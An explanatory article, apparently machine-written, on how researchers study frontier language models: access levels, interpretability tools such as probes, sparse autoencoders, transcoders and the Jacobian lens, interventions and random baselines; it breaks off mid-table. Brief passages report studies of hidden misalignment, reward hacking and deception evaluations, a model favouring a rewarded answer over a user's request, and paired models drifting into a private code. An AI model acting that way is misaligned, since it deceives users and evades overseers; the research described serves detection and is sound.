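# Studying Frontier AI Models Empirically: Interpretability Tools, Internal Planning, Sandwiching and Capability Removal

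## What these studies try to measure, and what access they need

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment should come next. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs fit a vast body of text, instead of writing its rules by hand. Nobody can then point to where the finished model stores a fact or determines an answer, so researchers who want to know what it contains, or whether people can control it, have to run experiments. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, and a good part of it addresses four practical questions.

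One question is whether the tools that read a model's internals can be trusted. A tool might label an internal pattern "deception", and that pattern might appear while the model answers a customer. The label may be right, or the tool may produce equally plausible labels when given noise. Another question is whether models plan ahead. If a model writes a line of verse ending in "light" to rhyme with "night", the text doesn't show whether the model arrived at "light" only at the end of the line or represented it internally from the first word and shaped the line around it.

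Sandwiching experiments study supervision. For example, laypeople might use a model to answer medical questions while doctors score the answers. The name refers to the model's ability, which falls between that of the two groups. Developers would also like to remove a single skill from a model and leave the rest. OpenAI filtered the training text of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Researchers still have to test whether the models lack that knowledge and whether a little further training would restore it.

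### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which a model might handle as "com", "put" and "ation". The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. A transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

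At every position in the text runs one vector that each layer reads and adds to. This is the residual stream. A typical layer makes two additions to it:

$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}$$

In these models, attention brings information to each position from earlier ones. The layer computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it may draw on, and takes more information from positions whose keys match the query more closely. The shares taken from each position are $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$, where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns raw scores into shares that add up to one. The feed-forward part then transforms the information at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns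 the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token.

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the vectors the model computes for a particular input, each at one layer and one position. Tools for reading a model's internals mostly work on activations, while permanently removing a skill requires changing the weights. Information flows only forwards through the text, so an activation at the start of a line of verse exists before any of the words that follow. If it already carries information about the rhyme, researchers have reason to investigate whether the model planned it.

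Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in its training data, which for gpt-oss contained trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Each training step computes gradients, which are numbers that show how much, and in which direction, a small change in each weight would change the training error. Researchers also use gradients for other purposes, such as finding which parts of a model affect an output.

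### Measuring by proxy

Researchers have to infer the presence of a concept, a plan or reliable supervision, or the absence of a skill, because they can't observe these directly. They rely on measurements such as the accuracy of a small classifier on activations, a change in the output after an intervention, agreement with a doctor's mark, or a low score on a test of forbidden knowledge. Methodologists in the social sciences have names for the ways such inferences can fail, and those names apply well here.

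Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a low score on a multiple-choice biology test is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed if the model has only learned to answer badly in that format. Developers' own tests may have the same problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which outside staff examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend).

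A study has internal validity if the thing the researcher changed caused the difference the researcher saw. If laypeople with a model's help also had twice as long to work on the medical questions, the extra time could explain their better scores. Missing facts about a model can also undermine internal validity. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its RLHF training, then learned after publication, from several credible sources, that the model had never had any, which invalidated the explanation but not the observation. They also cite a team that declined to compare two families of OpenAI models because it could not establish that instruction training was the only difference between them.

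External validity is whether a result holds beyond the models, tasks and people in the study. Evidence that a model plans ahead when writing rhymed verse may not apply to code, where no rhyme fixes the end point in advance.

### Which study needs which access

How well a researcher can guard against these failures depends heavily on what access the model's owner allows. Bucknall and Trager sort access into five categories: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and a "meta" category that covers training data, snapshots from different stages of training, families of related models, and information about how the developer built the model. The distinction between inspecting and modifying is particularly important for studies of internal planning. Researchers can find information about a future word in an activation by inspection alone, but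 to show that this information affects the text, they have to change it and see whether the text changes.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Where the four kinds of study need it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Sandwiching; checking whether a removed skill still shows |
| Activations | Read internal vectors, or overwrite them in mid-computation | Testing interpretability tools; looking for a plan and for its effects |
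| Gradients | Compute how weights or activations bear on an output | Quicker searches for relevant components; stronger attempts to draw out a hidden skill |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Most removal methods; measuring how fast a skill returns; planting a known property to test a tool |
| The pretraining run | Choose the training text and keep snapshots | Removing a skill by leaving out its material, with an unfiltered twin for comparison |

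Policy writing usually describes access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box always means access to outputs only, and white-box always means access to the full internals, but definitions of grey-box vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, whereas *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) excludes fine-tuning from grey-box access. If a report uses only the term "grey-box", readers therefore can't tell which operations the evaluators could perform.

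Researchers can work with a model's internals without having a copy of them. A server can train a classifier on activations and return only its accuracy, or zero out a component without displaying its values. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for the general arrangement, in which users run whatever processes they like but cannot copy the weights. Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers who disagreed about how much this kind of access would allow. One thought that outsiders could trace causes inside a model without seeing the numbers, but another objected that any such service would reveal the sizes and counts of the model's parts, which companies keep secret.

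*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, on the grounds that answers to queries faithfully show how the system would behave in practice. That is a fair argument for auditing a deployed product, but a weak one for assessing the underlying model. Charnock and colleagues note that the safeguards around a released model can hide its capabilities, and that query limits can keep evaluators from reaching statistically sound results. Neither problem necessarily invalidates a sandwiching study, but outputs alone can't support a claim that a skill is gone if safeguards may be hiding it.

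### Why outsiders work on open-weight models

Most laboratories keep the weights of their best models private, so outside researchers use models with published weights. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers in April 2023. Of these, 25 dealt with interpretability, and none of those relied solely on an application programming interface (API), the automated channel through which companies sell access. Fourteen of the 25 used the researchers' own in-house models, nine used open ones, and two used a mix. Among the 18 papers from academic groups, ten used open models and one used an in-house model. The sample started from papers by five AI developers and research companies and the works that cited them, so it probably overstates the in-house share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes third parties' access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

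Open models can be large. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, trained sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features) on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, no one had published such a tool for a model of that size before.

Downloadable models usually come without the access in the bottom row of the table. Outsiders can fine-tune gpt-oss and measure how quickly the filtered biology knowledge returns, but they cannot compare it with an otherwise identical model that OpenAI trained on unfiltered text. They also don't know in detail what gpt-oss was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing the main public datasets used to build its model. Fully open models provide some of this access. To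 find out what a set of human preference data had taught a model, Goodfire needed the data, the intermediate snapshots and the training recipes. It could get them because Ai2, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of these for its Olmo models.

When a laboratory reports finding a plan inside its own closed model, an outsider can check the reasoning and statistics, query the public version to see whether the behaviour occurs, and apply the method to an open model. Success on the open model would show that the method is sound in at least one case, though a failure might only mean that the two models differ. The outsider cannot repeat the intervention on the original model or find out how many examples the researchers tried before choosing the ones they published. If the laboratory claims to have removed a skill, the outsider also cannot fine-tune the altered model to see whether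 the skill comes back.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outside organisations more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It explained that Anthropic cannot publish all of its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering snapshots, source code and training data according to each project's needs, and reports that Goodfire will analyse models while they train. As described, this access covers every row of the table except choosing the training text.

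Access is more limited than the list suggests. Apollo has six people on site for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

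Restrictions on publication are the harder issue for anyone who has to judge the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it redacts confidential material but does not seek to approve whole reports. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its own work. Even when evaluators get good terms, the public has to rely on their judgement of the evidence because it cannot rerun the experiment. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR sensibly tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public material.

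### Does this research need frontier models?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs large models. If small models were enough, closed weights would be little more than an inconvenience. The company holds that large models differ in kind from small ones, with sudden changes that nobody predicted, and it adds four reasons. First, the most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. Third, researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow. Fourth, if large models prove dangerous, convincing evidence will have to come from large models.

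Anthropic builds frontier models and gives this argument as a major reason for its own existence, so it has a stake in the conclusion. It concedes that safety research of this kind may speed up the release of dangerous technology. People with no such stake have supported part of the argument. Abilities that only larger models have came up in seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews. One researcher mentioned variable binding, the ability to let "x" stand for a given word and keep using it that way. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, and it seemed hardly worth studying the mechanism of a skill in a model that barely had it.

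*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* argues for working on weaker models, even though it accepts as "mostly right" the objection that today's models differ too much from the dangerous ones to come. One reason it gives is that some experiments need a model researchers can trust. To test a detector of hidden misalignment, for example, researchers train misalignment into one copy of a model and leave another copy clean, and the comparison fails if the clean copy was already misaligned. The strongest model they can trust may be well behind the frontier.

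The other main reason is cost. If an experiment needs a million runs of a model, and the AI labour to set it up costs as much as a thousand runs, the total is about 1,001,000 runs. Redesigning it for a model that costs a hundredth as much to run, with ten times the labour, cuts the total to the cost of 20,000 runs of the original model. This is a real saving only if the small version is equally informative, and according to the essay, some value will usually be lost.

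Anthropic's point about growth is also a reason to study small models, since measuring a trend across sizes requires both small and large ones. The need for frontier access otherwise differs across the four questions. If a tool cannot beat noise on a small model, access to a frontier model will not fix it, though a tool that passes on a small model may still fail on larger ones. Planning studies need a model that can do the task, and rhyming does not require a very capable one. Sandwiching needs a gap in ability between evaluator and model, which researchers can create by choosing weaker evaluators. Removal studies need a model that has the skill to begin with, so Anthropic's argument is hard to counter when the skill is dangerous and only the strongest systems have it.

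## How the main interpretability tools produce their readings

The main interpretability tools all turn activations into something a person can read, such as a score, a list of features, a diagram, a ranking of words or a few lines of prose, but they rest on different assumptions. Linear probes require the most advance knowledge, because the researcher has to name a property and supply examples of it. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders rely only on the assumption that each activation is made up of a few directions. The Jacobian lens is limited to content that the model could put into words. Natural language autoencoders don't restrict the reading to a fixed format, but they depend on another language model to write it.

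### Linear probes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the language of a passage. They run the model on many passages, some in Spanish and some not, record the activation $h$ at one layer and position for each, and label it 1 or 0. Training then finds a vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the Spanish passages and close to 0 for the others. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe's score for a new passage depends on how far the activation lies along it.

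If the probe does well on passages outside its training set, and clearly better than always guessing the more common answer, then a linear classifier can recover the property at that layer. However, the model may not use the property. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists this as the main limitation of probes. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If all the Spanish passages are news reports and all the others are fiction, the probe may detect news rather than Spanish.

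Researchers can also get a direction without training a classifier by subtracting one average activation from another. For example, they can record the activation just before a model answers "Tell me about volcanoes" and subtract the average activation for the same request about a hundred other subjects. This is less work, but the direction still mixes the intended concept with anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts.

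### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts the researcher thought to look for, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They rely on the superposition hypothesis, which is that models give concepts overlapping directions and so represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. If only a few concepts are active at once, an SAE may be able to learn these directions from a large sample of activations.

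He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They give the standard equations for an activation $x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) or applies a stricter cut-off, so that most strengths end up at zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the classic version, training minimises

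$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths times a chosen weight $\lambda$.

A small example shows why the penalty is necessary. Take a two-dimensional activation $x = (3, 2)$ and three features with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Strengths of 3, 2 and 0 reproduce $x$ exactly, but so do 3.6, 2.8 and 1, as do infinitely many other combinations. The penalty favours the first combination because its strengths add up to 5, while those of the second add up to 7.4.

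Now let the encoder use the same three directions, with an offset of −0.5 for each feature, and let $\lambda = 1$ and the decoder's offset be zero. The encoder computes

$$(3 - 0.5,\;\; 2 - 0.5,\;\; -3.4 - 0.5) = (2.5,\;\; 1.5,\;\; -3.9)$$

and the ReLU turns this into strengths of 2.5, 1.5 and 0. The decoder returns $\hat{x} = (2.5, 1.5)$. The squared error is 0.5 and the penalty is 4, for a total of 4.5. An exact reconstruction would have no error but a penalty of 5, so training prefers the inexact one. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this effect as a shrinkage bias, which makes active features look weaker than they are.

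Newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of active features, known as $L_0$, instead of their total strength. JumpReLU, which He and colleagues use, leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Without the offsets and with a threshold of 0.5, it would give strengths of 3 and 2 in the example and a perfect reconstruction. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values. If it kept only one, it would reconstruct $(3, 0)$ and lose the second feature.

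The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. Suppose the example's data also contain the activation $(-3, -4)$. The original SAE, with its offsets, gives the third feature a strength of 4.5 and reconstructs $(-2.7, -3.6)$, with a squared error of 0.25. The average error over the two activations is 0.375. Guessing their mean, $(0, -1)$, would give an average error of 18, so the FVE is $1 - 0.375/18$, or about 0.98. Definitions differ slightly between papers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the variance of the errors by the variance of the activations, so making the same error every time would not lower the score.

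An SAE can have a high FVE and still lose information that the model's predictions depend on. He et al. also replaced the model's real activations with the reconstructions and measured how much its predictions worsened. On Qwen3-1.7B, raising the target number of active features from 80 to 160 had little effect on the FVE but generally brought the model's performance closer to the original. The extra features apparently accounted for little variance but still affected the output, which is a good reason to report both measures.

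An SAE outputs a list of numbered features and their strengths. To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most and check which tokens it promotes. The FVE is evidence that the learned directions approximate the activation, but it doesn't measure whether the labels are accurate. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the model uses the features as units.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

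SAEs describe what is in an activation but not how the model computes with it. Transcoders approximate that computation. They use much the same encoder and decoder as SAEs but are trained differently. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, explains that an SAE learns to rebuild its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can therefore substitute the transcoder for the layer and work with a few active features instead of thousands of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

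Results conflict on whether transcoders are as good as SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Gemma Scope* found that on a Gemma 2 model with about two billion parameters, transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs trained on the same layers' outputs did. The possible explanations it gives include a poor fit between transcoders and newer architectures, and errors in either team's code.

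In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can then represent a concept that persists through many layers, which simplifies the resulting diagrams. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original was at least 80% confident.

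More recent training methods still leave much of the variance unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base with a budget of 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely over the 36 layers. These transcoders left 27% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 features. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had a fixed budget of ten active features per token, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained.

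To explain a single output despite such errors, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for one prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the original output exactly. It also makes the input to each feature a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

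$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

An attribution graph, also known as a feature circuit, shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the features, the errors and the possible outputs. Even short prompts can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the pruned graph has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and reach the output through features that promote each word's initial.

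The graph is evidence about how features combined on one prompt, given where attention moved information, but it doesn't explain why attention moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns. Arrows never lead into error nodes, so the graph doesn't explain whatever passes through them. More importantly, the replacement might produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model. The exact match between their outputs cannot rule this out, because the added errors guarantee that match whatever the mechanism.

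### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses the model's own vocabulary instead of learning a dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of consciousness, but the method does not depend on that theory.

The logit lens, the forerunner of the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding, the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into token scores. This works reasonably well in late layers, but earlier layers represent information in different coordinates, so the same step often produces nonsense. The Jacobian lens translates the activation into the final layer's coordinates before applying the unembedding.

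To find the translation, researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

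$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's usual normalisation step. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens. The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to make the model output a word with effects specific to how the concept is used in that prompt.

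The output ranks every token in the vocabulary. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the developer platform Hugging Face, tried the lens on a 34-layer Gemma model with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, although the word was not in the prompt. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

A high rank means that the activation tends to make the model say that word, now or later. The lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to express, and it can miss anything the model doesn't represent in a form it can readily put into words. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next token.

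The lens also accounts for only a small part of each activation. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder, and the lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. In one test, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the lens part for another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, had this effect in 5%. The lens therefore seems to capture most of what matters for the model's answers to such questions, though the test doesn't show whether this holds for other behaviour.

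### Natural language autoencoders

Like SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) compress an activation and then rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds them from two copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, estimates the activation from the description alone.

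Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so the team starts with a warm-up. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

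Reinforcement learning then trains them together. For each activation $h$, the verbaliser writes a description $z$ and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is:

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2$$

AR stands for the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the error cannot pass backwards through a choice of words as it does through ordinary layers. The reconstructor is simpler to train, since it only has to predict the activation from the text. The NLAs the team evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

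The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs without the warm-up drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. The warm-up helps prevent this, as does a penalty when the verbaliser's word probabilities move too far from a reference. To check for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

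The FVE applies to a whole description, so it doesn't show whether any one sentence is accurate. Some sentences make false statements about the prompt. The verbaliser is also a capable language model that could infer things the activation doesn't contain. The warm-up may add its own bias, since it trains the verbaliser on one model's guesses about what another is processing.

### Interventions that test a reading

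All of these readings are hypotheses about what a model is doing. To test one, researchers change the activation and observe the output.

In an ablation, they remove something. If the first feature in the SAE example stood for "French", they could subtract its contribution, $2.5 \times (1, 0)$, from the activation $(3, 2)$. This leaves $(0.5, 2)$, so some "French" remains because the SAE underestimated its strength. Removing everything along a direction $v$ of length one, with

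$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

leaves $(0, 2)$. Ameisen and colleagues often go past zero and reverse a feature's sign. When they did this to features for the final digit of 36 while Claude 3.5 Haiku was computing 36 + 59, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit survived, as the attribution graph had suggested, and the 8 is what two numbers ending in 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The graph got the separate treatment of tens and ones right without predicting the exact numbers.

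Damage after an ablation is weak evidence without a control, because removing almost anything can hurt a model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set chosen transcoder features to zero when a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five when it had failed. They repeated both interventions with random features. Zeroing random features also occasionally hurt performance, but amplifying them never improved it, so the improvement from amplifying the chosen features is the more persuasive result. An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, since another component may carry the same information.

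Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copy one activation from the Paris run into the Rome run. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 in the source run, 0.1 in the other and 0.45 after patching, the activation has restored half of the difference:

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1} = 0.5$$

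Testing every layer and position this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. It is much faster but less exact.

Patching can also target a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues measure how strongly an activation points along two lens directions, then swap the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *J-Space* reports that in their test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer from eight to six. Across a larger set of swaps, the model gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The lens directions therefore influence such answers but don't fully control them.

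Steering adds a direction to the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ can come from a probe, an SAE feature, a lens direction or a difference between averages, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. He and colleagues used SAE features that were active during a sample refusal to steer Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. They counted any response containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a response that apologised and then helped would also have counted.

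Researchers can edit an NLA's description of an activation, rebuild the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and steer the model with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had been giving even numbers to a user who wanted odd ones because a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. This is good evidence that the descriptions had picked up something that influenced the model's answers, although the behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through the public API.

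Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. Very strong steering can also push activations far outside their usual range, where the model may produce nonsense. Ablation and patching with realistic values are better tests of whether the model normally relies on the direction.

### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Labelled examples | Form of the reading | Main cost | Access needed |
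|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | A score for one property | Collecting good examples | Activations |
| SAE | No, but features need labels afterwards | Strengths of learned features | Training a dictionary for each layer studied | Activations |
| Transcoders and attribution graph | No, but features need labels afterwards | A diagram for one prompt | Training across all layers, then interpreting each graph | Activations, gradients and weights |
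| Jacobian lens | No | A ranking of single tokens | One fit per model, on 100 to 1,000 texts | Activations, gradients and the unembedding |
| NLA | No | A short text | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | Activations, and the ability to train copies |

If the question is already precise and good examples exist, a probe is usually the best place to start. It needs little enough compute to run on every token, and its errors are easy to count. Unsupervised tools are more useful when a model has behaved oddly and nobody knows why. An NLA can express a relation that a list of single tokens cannot, such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker". But its readings are harder to check, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

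Free-text readings also take a lot of computation. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for each reading, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and probes need far less computation per reading and might be able to monitor a whole training run.

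Outsiders studying open-weight models can often skip training these tools because others have published trained ones. *J-Space* used a ready-made lens from Neuronpedia, a site that offers them for dozens of models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for several. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open models. The *circuit-tracer* library makes them with existing transcoders and lets users set features to any value to test the graph. A tool fitted to one version of a model may become less accurate after fine-tuning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions but did not study it carefully, so anyone who has altered a model should check the tool again before relying on it.

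## Testing a tool against random baselines and known answers

Probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and other interpretability tools give a reading even on a model that has learned nothing. Neuroscience had a similar problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

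*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. A probe on the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews distinguished positive from negative sentences better than chance. Random weights scramble a sentence but preserve information about its words, so a probe can still detect words such as "awful". The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network computes sentiment.

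### Null baselines

The simplest safeguard is a null baseline, a deliberately uninformative version of the tool or the model that the real one has to outperform. Hewitt and Liang introduced a version for probes in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the model is not expected to represent them, so the probe can only succeed by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes for parts of speech both score 95%, but one scores 65% on the control task and the other 90%. Their selectivities are 30 and 5 points, so the second probe's high score may mostly reflect its capacity to memorise.

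Researchers can also repeat the whole analysis on a model with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists variants that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels or resetting a single block of layers. With $B$ randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

Heap and colleagues applied this idea to SAEs by training them on transformers with random weights. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), the overall scores were similar to those for trained transformers in several settings. SAEs can therefore score high on those measures even when the model has learned nothing.

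*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline freezes the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trains the encoder. A second freezes the encoder at its random starting values and trains the decoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start is at least 0.8.

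They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three measures besides explained variance. For interpretability, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, and measures how well it predicts that concept. Causal editing copies feature values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still have its people speaking French.

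The headline results are close. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures come from different baselines, as the results for one SAE design (BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B) show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
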